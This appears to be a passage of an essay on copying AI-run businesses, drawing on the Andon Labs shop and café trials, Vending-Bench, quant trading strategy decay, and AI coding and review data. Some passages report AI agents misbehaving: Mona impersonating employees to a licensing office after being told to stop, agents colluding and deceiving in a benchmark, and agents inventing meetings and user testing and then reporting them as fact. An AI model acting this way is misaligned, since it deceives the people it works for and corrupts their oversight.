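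Luna's early reports were encouraging. On the 13th day, it wrote that revenue was growing and that it had started a book club (Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*). By September, $40,000 of the $100,000 was gone, and sales were far below the cost of Luna's computing. An owner who had copied the shop after two weeks because of Luna's reports would have copied a loss-making business.

The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because the displayed balance seems to leave out some costs. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If sales didn't even pay for the computing, the remaining $2,500 would have had to cover the furniture, the stock and five months of wages, which is hardly possible. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and rent alone takes half of that.

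It is also unclear how much of the managing Luna did. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Fortune (2026) that the businesses had no human "decision-makers". But Andon Labs legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, and a clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI worked through a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. The clerk still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

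The café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account (quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning without giving the driver any way to get in. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and that much of the lost money had gone on one-time setup costs. But the café was still struggling in November, when most days brought fewer than ten purchases and computing cost at least as much as customers spent on many days (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

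Mona's behaviour changed when Andon Labs replaced its Gemini model with GPT-5.5. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista recalls that the old Mona was relaxed and open to ideas, while the new one counted stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. This is one employee's impression, and falling sales may also have affected Mona's questions. Still, it fits the concern that changing a company's model may change how the company is managed, even if its instructions stay the same.

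An ordinary owner would probably have closed the café by the summer. Andon Labs kept it open to find out how AI managers fail, rather than as a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In one serious failure, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, was told to stop, and then did it again under another employee's name. The founders' purpose makes the trials informative, but it also means that businesses don't close because they lose money or multiply because they make it.

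### Identical agents with different results

With only one shop and one café, nobody can tell how much of the result was luck. Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench, is better suited to judging this because it can start the same agent many times in the same conditions. The agent runs a vending machine, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the original 2025 paper, Axel Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and ran each model five times.

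The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, well above the $844 that IntuitionLabs gives for a human player. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. One of the agent's failures began when it treated its goods as delivered before they had arrived. It tried to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime.

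All five runs began with the same model, instructions and money. The copies were therefore as alike as possible at the start, yet one failed while others made money.

This makes it harder to choose the right agent to copy. If the profits of identical agents have a standard deviation equal to half their average, an owner who compares two different agents by running each five times would detect a real 30% difference in average profit only about 13% of the time. She can run each agent a thousand times in a simulation, but with a street shop she gets only one slow run while paying $7,500 a month in rent.

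Later models have done better with each release, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, ranks models by average final balance over several runs, so a model with a high rank may still fail in some runs. In a further version, Arena, several agents compete. Claude Opus 4.6 and some later models colluded or deceived others there. Anthropic adjusted the training of Opus 4.8 in response, which reduced the deception.

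Andon Labs also ran four real radio stations, giving each agent $20 and the same instructions but a different model. In five months the stations together earned a few hundred dollars, which they immediately spent on songs. Bug.hr's *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?* describes how differently the stations came to behave. The Gemini station used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" in about 99% of its commentary for 84 days in a row. The Claude station's use of the word "accountability" rose from 21 to 6,383 times a day after the agent read news about a killing. The GPT station didn't develop this kind of repetition.

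These differences might come from the models, but because each model ran only one station, they might also come from what each agent happened to read or say early on. A second Claude station that had searched for sports results that day might have developed quite differently. The differences also didn't clearly affect success. At one moment Claude's station had 17 listeners and $1.80, while GPT's had two listeners and $53.

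Even when one agent does better than another, the people they represent may not notice. In April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell goods for 69 employees, and the agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total. Some agents got clearly better prices than others, but the people they represented couldn't tell. Customers who can't see that their agent is worse have no reason to switch, so selection between agents depends on someone else comparing the results.

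### Invented facts that become memories

An AI worker that runs a business for months produces more text than its model can take in at once, so it has to rely on notes. If an invented fact gets into the notes, the worker may later treat it as true.

Claudius did this in its first month. It claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and responded with alarm when employees pointed out that it had no body. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, at which it was told that it had been altered to think it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

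The journalist Evan Ratliff saw the same problem at HurumoAI, a start-up he founded in 2025 with AI agents as his co-founders and staff. As he described in *Wired*, each agent had a document that served as its memory. The error spread in three steps:

1. Ratliff asked for news, and an agent with nothing to report made something up, such as a round of user testing that nobody had carried out.
2. Software added a summary of the conversation to the agent's memory.
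3. The next time somebody asked about progress, the agent looked in its memory, found the user testing there and reported it as a fact.

People also misremember things, but a new employee doesn't inherit their predecessor's false memories, as a copied AI worker does. Suppose the ferry company's booking worker writes 20 notes a week and invents 1% of them. After a year it has about ten false notes, perhaps including a hotel discount that no one promised. If the company then makes 100 exact copies, they all start with the same ten, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the errors. The owner would have to check the notes against sources outside the worker's memory, such as bank records or the original emails. She could instead copy the worker without its memory, but the copies would then lack what it had correctly learned about the passengers.

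### Copying a whole company of agents

Some programs already let a user copy an entire organization of agents. Paperclip is a platform that arranges AI agents into companies, with job titles, goals and lines of authority. Fusion, another program, advertises that it can import such a company with a single command, which would let a user start a hundred identical companies in an afternoon. It offers 16 companies with more than 440 agents in total.

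That would copy the organization chart and the instructions, but it wouldn't supply any customers. The template could also come from a company that has never sold anything, whereas a restaurant chain has to run a first restaurant before it can copy one. The vendor's claims show that copying is easy, but there is no good public evidence yet that the copies make money or perform alike.

The trials with real money can't fill this gap, because there have been only a handful, nearly all by one start-up. Odd mistakes, such as an AI manager ordering eggs for a café with no stove, are also more newsworthy than an AI running a warehouse without trouble. The publicity can also bring in customers who want to see the AI rather than buy coffee. Nobody has followed a population of AI-run businesses through even two rounds of selection to see whether copies of the most profitable ones are also profitable.

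In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, to outside users through a waiting list, partly so that more people can run experiments. If the company published the results of every business, including those that closed, researchers could compare copies of the same agent in different places and see whether the best ones stayed ahead.

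## What do quantitative trading firms show about cheap copying of strategies?

Quantitative trading firms use computer programs to decide which shares and other assets to buy and sell. A trading strategy is code, so copying it costs almost nothing, and a firm can measure the strategy's profit every day. Economists have tracked hundreds of trading strategies over decades, a much longer record than exists for AI-run shops. Their findings show what can happen to a practice when copying is cheap and results arrive quickly.

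### From discovery to crowding

Researchers proposed a simple strategy in 1990. Each day, it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back later for less. A share three percentage points below the average gets three times the money of one that was one point below. The purchases and short sales are equal in value, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect. The strategy makes money when investors have overreacted and prices partly move back.

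Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated this strategy on past prices and found that its expected return had declined over the years, while the money in funds that bought some shares and sold others short had grown almost exponentially. They attribute the decline to competition, better technology and changes in the market, such as smaller swings in share prices. To keep up their returns, funds traded with more borrowed money, or leverage. LeCompte, in *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, reports their estimate that the leverage funds needed had increased 4.5-fold by 2007.

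Each added copy of a strategy lowers the return because buying a share pushes up its price. Suppose a share costs £10.00 today and will be worth £10.10 tomorrow. Each fund that runs the strategy buys 1,000 shares, and each fund's purchase raises the price they all pay by 1p. Trading costs each fund another 2p per share.

| Funds running the strategy | Profit per share | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|
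| 1 | 7p | £70 |
| 2 | 6p | £120 |
| 4 | 4p | £160 |
| 6 | 2p | £120 |
| 8 | 0p | £0 |

A firm that owned the strategy and could keep it secret would stop at four copies. Rivals would go past four, because a fifth fund can still make 3p a share, even though its purchases cost each of the others 1p a share. So when rivals can imitate a strategy cheaply, they can eliminate a profit that a single owner would have kept by limiting the number of copies.

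A trading strategy's advantage shrinks as it spreads, unlike that of the twice-a-day shops in the bakery example, which multiplied by 1.2 however common they became. The strategy therefore stops spreading before it takes over the market. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer developed an ecological theory of markets along these lines, in which a strategy resembles a species and the money invested in it resembles its population. Lo's "adaptive markets hypothesis" similarly treats groups of traders as competing species, whose opportunities for profit appear and disappear as they adapt to each other.

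### What happens after publication?

Any trader can copy a strategy published in an academic journal for the price of a subscription. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 predictors of share returns from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they simulated buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the 20% with the lowest.

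| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After those years, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor's returns during the original study's sample period with its returns afterward. They estimate that returns were 26% lower once the sample ended and 58% lower after publication. A pattern found by luck should fade as soon as the sample ends, even if it is never published. They therefore treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 points to investors who learned from the research. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication, and returns fell further where the shares were cheap to trade.

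Later studies agree that returns fall but dispute the cause. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tested 72 strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell by 43% after publication. Signs of overfitting (mistaking accidents in old data for real patterns), such as more complicated formulas, predicted larger falls. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a strategy added very little to the prediction. The best single predictor was the year of publication, with newer strategies losing more. Either overfitting or copying could explain this, since researchers may have searched harder for patterns in recent years, or traders may have become quicker to copy published strategies.

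Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) raise a more direct objection in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer for ones that would have predicted returns, and compared these with about 200 published predictors. After the years originally studied, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and those found by computer kept 51%. So publication itself may matter less than McLean and Pontiff suggest. But this doesn't rule out copying, because traders could search the same accounts, and many of the themes found by computer also appeared in the journals.

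Returns also fall slowly. According to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), they are down about 25% three years after the original data end, 40% after five years and 50% after ten. The effect of luck on the original results should disappear within months, so the later part of the fall probably reflects a real change in the market. Such a slow fall for recipes that anyone can copy suggests that something other than the cost of copying holds traders back.

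Evidence from other countries also suggests that knowing a strategy is not always enough to use it. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 patterns in stock returns across 39 markets. They found that the returns from trading on these patterns fell reliably after publication only in the United States, although traders everywhere could read the same journals. They suggest that barriers to trading kept markets separate.

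Published strategies now earn very little in the United States. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, calculated the median monthly return before trading costs for about 200 of these strategies.

| Period | All shares | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Chen and Welch conclude that the patterns were real but that investors' trading has largely eliminated them. They tested the strategies in their standard form, so the results don't apply to strategies that use private data or combine many signals with machine learning.

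Strategies that rely on AI may decay too, but the evidence is thinner. *AlphaAgent* (2025) reports that a public library of trading signals lost nearly all its power to predict Chinese share prices within five years, and attributes this to crowding. New signals from the paper's own AI system kept their predictive power, but the system's developers ran this test themselves, on historical data. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tested a public forecasting model by retraining it every week, and found that its risk-adjusted returns declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. Returns did not fall abruptly when the model was released, so it is hard to tell whether copying caused the decline. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), the number of similar strategies launched in the same year had no direct effect on average decay. Strategies decayed most when firms had launched them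 after an unusually good period for that type of strategy.

Crowding probably explains part of the decline in returns, since a real pattern would not otherwise fade for ten years in the country where trading is cheapest. But nobody has cleanly separated the effect of crowding from the effects of luck and changes in the market.

### Similar strategies failing together

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative funds in history lost large amounts of money at the same time. Their losses for the month so far ranged from 5% to 30%, although most other kinds of hedge fund were having an ordinary week. Khandani and Lo suggest the following sequence:

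1. At least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on mortgage-related investments.
2. Its sales pushed down shares that similar funds owned. It also had to buy back the shares it had sold short, which pushed up shares that similar funds had sold short too.
3. Those funds lost money and reduced their own holdings, which moved prices further in the same direction.
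4. On 10 August, prices recovered much of the ground they had lost or gained.

These funds had arrived at overlapping portfolios by using similar methods on similar data, without copying each other's code. Leverage made the overlap more dangerous. A fund that holds £8 of shares for every £1 of its own money loses 8% of that money when the shares fall by 1%. Crowding had lowered returns, which encouraged funds to borrow more, so losses forced them to sell sooner.

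Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, and they ask readers to be sceptical of their account. In a follow-up using data on individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) date a brief burst of selling to the morning of 1 August and a longer one to 6 August. They also think some firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares stopped doing so on 8 August, which would have made prices move more.

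Funds that reduced their holdings on 9 August missed part of the next day's recovery. A manager who closed every strategy that lost money that week would have closed some that still worked. Measuring results often lets a firm act sooner, but when rivals hold the same shares, a strategy's weekly results may depend mainly on what those rivals were forced to sell.

### One server out of eight

A copying error can also cost much more in trading than in a bakery. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes one at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares.

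In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still had an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

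On 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million unintended trades and lost over $460 million. A bakery branch that gets a batch wrong loses only its own profits, but Knight's one faulty copy out of eight could spend the whole firm's money.

Knight's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The ferry owner who plans to restore version 1 of her booking worker whenever a variant fails could have the same trouble. Version 1 may have worked well a year ago, but the booking program and the harbour's system may have changed since, so she would have to test version 1 again before relying on it.

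Better checking would probably have prevented the loss. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC thinks a rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have caught the mistake. Intel's engineers, by contrast, compared each new factory with the original at four levels. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013.

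### Keeping rivals from copying

Secrecy is very valuable if imitation destroys profits. *AlphaX* (2025) quotes a book about the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, which made employees sign thirty-page nondisclosure agreements that kept even retired staff from saying much. Trading firms also use non-compete agreements, which temporarily bar departing employees from working for a rival. A one-year delay can protect much of a strategy's value if the strategy would have decayed soon anyway.

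Jane Street, one of the largest trading firms, doesn't use non-competes. In April 2024 it sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had left Jane Street to work there, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, accusing them of taking a secret strategy for trading options in India. Levine (2025), in *The Indian Options Trade Was Too Good (Correct)*, says the strategy's first results were so good that people at Jane Street thought they were a mistake. The strategy made over $1 billion in 2023, according to The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets*.

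The two sides disagreed about what the traders had taken with them and about the damage. The traders said the business rested on their experience and expertise, not on secret algorithms (BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute*). Jane Street claimed it had lost more than $150 million in profits, while Schadewald said the pair had made Millennium about $4 million by mid-April (Bloomberg News's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets*). Both figures could be accurate, because competition between two firms can lower one firm's profits by more than it adds to the other's, as in the table of eight funds.

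Jane Street's lawsuit made its secret harder to keep. The judge refused to stop the traders from using the strategy during the case, and told Jane Street to "put up and identify your trade secret" (BNN Bloomberg, May 2024). He later ordered the firm to show the traders its description of the secret, over its objection that this would give them a "roadmap" for further theft (BNN Bloomberg, July 2024). The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms (Claims Journal, 2024), so the court never decided whether the strategy was a trade secret.

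The lawsuit also drew the attention of India's market regulator, according to *Sebi unravels Jane Street's 'sinister' trades*. In July 2025 the regulator barred Jane Street from the Indian market and accused it of manipulating prices. The case was still at an interim stage in February 2026, with about $567 million of alleged unlawful gains in dispute, according to XTB's *Jane Street*.

When a human trader leaves a firm, she takes her experience with her, and a court can't easily separate it from the firm's secrets. An AI worker can't resign and join a rival, so its employer would keep its experience, which is stored in files. But anyone who stole the files would have an exact copy of that experience, while a firm that hires a trader gets only what she remembers. Stealing code already leads to criminal cases. In Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*, a Californian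 trader accused of taking a former employer's code told a federal jury that he had used no secret recipe in his new venture.

### What a copied strategy leaves out

Two firms with the same strategy can have different results because one trades more cheaply. Chen and Welch cite a study of 204 published strategies since 2005. After costs, the average strategy lost about 0.01% a month when traded in the standard way but gained about 0.04% when traded to minimize costs.

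Some strategies hold shares for only seconds, so they also need fast computers and trading systems. Others depend on data that a firm has bought or collected itself. A firm also needs capital that lets it survive a bad week without selling. A rival that copied the code of a fund with patient investors, but itself relied on short-term loans, might have had to sell in August 2007 just before prices recovered.

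The ability to find new strategies may be the hardest thing to copy. Suppose a firm finds ten equally good strategies a year, and each loses half its profit every year. The firm's total profit settles at the equivalent of 20 new strategies. A rival that copies all of the firm's code but finds nothing new starts at the same 20, then falls to 10 after one year, 5 after two and 2.5 after three. This leaves out crowding, which would also lower the original firm's profits for a while.

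Finding trading strategies has so far depended largely on teams of people. If AI workers could do this research, a firm could copy its research team as easily as its code. Its lead would then depend more on its data, its computing power and how well it kept rivals from getting the same AI workers. If rivals' AI researchers found the same strategies at about the same time, each strategy would lose its value sooner.

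### Selection of strategies and selection of firms

Selection probably acts faster on strategies than on the firms that use them. A firm can move money from a weak strategy to a strong one in a day. Knight had software that automatically stopped some of its strategies when their losses passed a limit. Market share shifts more slowly between firms. If one firm earns 20% a year, another earns 10%, and both reinvest everything, the first takes about eight years to double in size relative to the second. Outside investors could speed this up by moving their money, but they need a long time to tell skill from luck.

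A firm can therefore outlive nearly all of its strategies. The studies of published predictors track strategies but not the firms that used them, so they don't show how often this happens. A proper test would compare how long strategies stay profitable with how long firms survive, including firms that closed.

Choosing the best of many strategies doesn't always help. The best strategy that Chen and Welch tested on larger companies after 2005 earned 0.66% a month. But the strategies' results varied barely more than they would have by chance, and Chen and Welch's adjustment for luck reduced the 0.66% to 0.06%. A firm that had put all its money into that strategy would have been relying on a past return that was mostly luck.

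### How far does trading resemble other industries?

Conditions for selection are unusually favourable in trading because a firm can expand a strategy without finding premises, training staff or winning customers. Copying also harms the original more in trading. If too many funds run the same strategy, it loses money after costs and some of them drop it, whereas bakeries can all bake in the afternoon and people will still buy the bread. Two funds that buy the same share always affect each other, but copies of a ferry company's booking worker on two distant islands hardly do.

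The evidence also comes mainly from strategies that researchers published, because successful firms keep theirs secret. Secret strategies may last longer because fewer people know about them, or they may stop working sooner if firms prefer strategies that make a lot of money quickly.

Businesses that sell online to the same customers may be the most similar to trading firms. If a translation agency staffed by AI workers found a cheap way to win clients through search advertisements, a thousand copies of it would bid for the same advertisements and drive up their price. The agency's owner might earn more by stopping at a few copies, whereas the owner of a good ferry company could copy it to every island that needed one.

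## Is slow market feedback the real limit on selection speed?

A trading firm can see a strategy's profit every day, but most businesses take much longer to find out whether a new practice works. In each selection cycle, somebody builds a new unit, the unit operates, and its owner learns from the results whether it is better than the alternatives. Copying AI staff mainly shortens the building step.

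In the bakery example, building a branch took only one year of each five-year cycle. If building took two years and proving, which means operating the branch and learning from its results, took the other three, instant copying would cut the 50 cycles from about 250 years to about 150. Selection would then be only five-thirds as fast. To make it ten times as fast with the same advantage per cycle, a whole cycle would have to fit into six months, so proving would also have to become six times as fast.

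An owner could open a second branch before she knows whether the first will succeed, and cheap AI staff would make this less risky. But she would be deciding without the first branch's results, so she would expand faster without choosing any better.

### Telling a good practice from a lucky one

Feedback latency is the delay between a decision and reliable evidence of whether it worked. The delay occurs because the decision's effects take time to appear, and it takes more time to distinguish them from ordinary fluctuations.

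Investing shows how long the second step can take. A strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a ratio of 0.5. Researchers commonly want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they believe the average extra return is really above zero. The expected t-statistic equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so it reaches 2 after (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)² years, or 16 years for this strategy.

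| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time until the expected t-statistic is 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 10 | About two weeks |

The calculation assumes that returns in different periods are independent, that their average and spread never change, and that the investor picked the strategy before seeing the results. Even then, only about half of strategies with a ratio of 0.5 would reach a t-statistic of 2 within 16 years. Raising that share to 80% takes about 31 years. If the investor picked the best of 100 strategies, she should require a t-statistic of about 3.5, which takes about 48 years.

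Checking the results more often hardly helps. Daily profits give many more data points than yearly profits, but each is much noisier relative to its average, and the two effects cancel out. High-frequency traders can learn within weeks because they make a great many small, nearly independent bets.

The same arithmetic applies to a shop or a ferry. Suppose a new practice earns a branch an average of £10,000 a year more than the old one, but the yearly difference between two similar branches varies by chance with a standard deviation of £20,000. The ratio of the gain to the standard deviation is again 0.5, so comparing one branch with another would take 16 years to give a t-statistic of 2.

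Selection can work with less certainty, though. The branch with the better practice would be ahead 69% of the time after one year, 81% after three years and 98% after 16 years. If the owner can cheaply undo a wrong choice, as she can with saved AI workers, choosing every year on weak evidence may bring more improvement than waiting to be sure. She has more reason to wait if the choice involves buying a ship.

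### What an owner can learn from bankruptcy

Knowing that a company failed is much less useful than knowing why. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over many years, its managers make millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, where to rent and what to advertise, and at the end they get one bit of information about all of them. If the company fails, they can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget or a new regulation.

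A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, and gives that much only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If 5% of companies fail each year, learning whether a particular company failed gives about 0.29 bits on average.

Selection can still use this feedback by comparing many companies, because good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors. But this process is slow and expensive. Branwen compares it to training game-playing programs by making thousands of slightly different versions and keeping those that score well. Methods that trace the score back to the parts of the program that produced it need 3 to 10 times fewer games, and sometimes even fewer.

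He argues that companies function because they have two feedback loops. The outer loop is profit and bankruptcy, which is slow but hard to game. The inner loop consists of managers, plans and internal measures such as the number of daily users, which give quick but possibly misleading guidance. He gives the example of 30 AI agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams. During each match, they learned from points for particular actions, which came often but didn't always go with winning. After each set of matches, the training program replaced agents that won less with altered copies of those that won more. This step also changed how much weight each agent gave to different kinds of points, so the outer loop could correct a misleading inner one.

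AI staff could make the inner loop much better. The ferry owner could keep a record of everything her booking worker had considered and trace a lost customer to a particular sentence in an email. She could restart a copy from just before it wrote the email and see what else it might have written, but she couldn't see how the customer would have reacted to those other versions.

When results arrive late, it is harder to tell which decision caused them. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of feedback delay on learning*, simulated organizations that divided resources among activities whose benefits arrived after different delays, using four learning methods that ranged from simple to sophisticated. Organizations that misjudged the delays learned badly whichever method they used. If the ferry company cuts maintenance, profits rise this month and the engines fail in two years.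 AI managers who reviewed the policy every month would get about 24 encouraging reports before the first breakdown, and reviewing it more often would only make them more confident in a bad policy.

### Ways to learn sooner

The most obvious use of cheap copies is to run many trials at once. If 100 branches test the same practice and chance affects each of them separately, the owner gets 100 years of evidence in one year. In practice the owner gets less, because branches share weather, fuel prices and recessions. The table shows how long it takes to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 if each trial alone has a ratio of 0.5.

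| Trials running at once | Results independent | Results have a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 | 2 months | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 1.6 years |

Even with this small correlation, going from 100 trials to 1,000 saves less than two months. The owner can do better by comparing branches that face the same conditions, since a recession then affects both sides of the comparison.

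Running trials in parallel also doesn't shorten the wait for delayed effects. If passengers take a year to decide whether to book again, the owner has to add a year to every figure in the table. With a thousand trials, she can measure the first month's results more precisely, but she still has to wait until the second summer to see what happens then.

Large trials can also change the market they are supposed to measure. A trial branch may only take customers from the company's other branches, as the ferry branch did when it won hotel bookings from the next island. Comparing the branches then counts the same customers twice, as a gain for one and a loss for the other. Hundreds of trial branches could also drive up local rents or use up the opportunity they were testing, as happens when too many traders follow the same strategy.

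Online experiments avoid some of these problems because a website can show two versions to different visitors at random on the same day. A company needs about 31,000 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 5.5% in the share of visitors who book. A travel site with 100,000 visitors a day gets enough in less than a day. The ferry company, with perhaps 200 a day, needs ten months. AI workers could design the test in a minute for either company, but the large company would gain more from them because it gets results sooner.

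Simulation might replace some trials. Patel suggests in *What fully automated firms will look like* that an AI chief executive could simulate several years of a market and compare a thousand strategies before choosing one. Branwen gives the example of PILCO, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. PILCO learned to balance a pole in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods can struggle to do so in 10,000, but it couldn't be used on much more complicated problems. A market is far more complicated, and it contains rivals who may be simulating the same thing. Patel still expects profit and loss to show whether a company's internal plans have drifted from reality.

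An owner could also judge new practices by early indicators, such as bookings in the first month. If these have a correlation of 0.5 with a branch's eventual profit, choosing branches by them yields about half as much improvement per round as choosing by eventual profit. But if a round takes three months instead of three years, the owner's branches improve about six times as fast. This strongly favors using imperfect indicators, but only as long as the correlation lasts. Selection itself may weaken it, for example by favoring a booking worker that raises its ratings by giving every customer a refund.

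In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated what can happen when a firm selects on the wrong measure. Language models played twelve employees who supervised an AI programmer. After each of five periods, each firm replaced its three lowest-ranked employees with altered copies of the highest-ranked. One firm ranked employees by how many tokens they used, treating token use as a sign of effort. The other ranked them by verified solutions per dollar of computing.

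| Firm ranked employees by | Value of verified work | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | $7,802 | $21,044 | Loss of $13,242 |
| Verified solutions per dollar | $8,229 | $5,623 | Profit of $2,605 |

Both firms selected equally often, but the first firm's selection favored waste. The simulation exaggerates how easily this happens, because the researchers also instructed that firm's employees to keep asking for more work. The dollar values depend on the researchers' assumptions about wages and the worth of a solution. The better measure also had a drawback. In a separate test on single tasks, supervisors told to economize accepted some faulty work too early and solved 25% of hard software problems, compared with 40% for supervisors told to keep going.

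### What happened when code became cheap to write?

Software should be one of the easiest industries to speed up, since a program needs no physical premises and its makers can see within hours how many people have downloaded it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much AI tools sped up each stage of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier.

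Developers using autocomplete and both kinds of AI agent made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions meant for users). The table lists the separate effects of autocomplete and of agents working alongside a developer, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer |
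|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and his co-authors explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. Fitted to the results for autocomplete, the model implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else changed. Agents have done better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

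Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them when starting a busy project. But non-AI tools produced much smaller lasting increases when measured the same way. The effect may be far smaller across a wider group of developers. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

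The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the app stores studied. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people haven't found them. They say use may catch up later, since their data cover barely a year of coding agents. Either way, if twice as many apps share the same number of users, each gets half as much feedback, and it takes twice as long to learn how good each one is. Cheaper app development can therefore increase variation while slowing down learning.

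### Review as a bottleneck

Code also has to pass review before it reaches customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output, measured as pull requests per developer, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order.

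Total pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The company responded mostly by automating the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for their size, author and month. Similarly, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them.

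This bottleneck comes from people rather than from the market, so an AI-staffed company might remove it. At least one company, StrongDM, is trying. Its instructions to its agents forbid human review of code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). At the company that He and colleagues studied, less human review didn't lead developers to reverse a larger share of their changes. That is encouraging, but reversals miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. If a company removes a check that finds faults in a day, and customers find them six months later, it builds faster but learns about those faults later.

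### Would more capable AI remove the limit?

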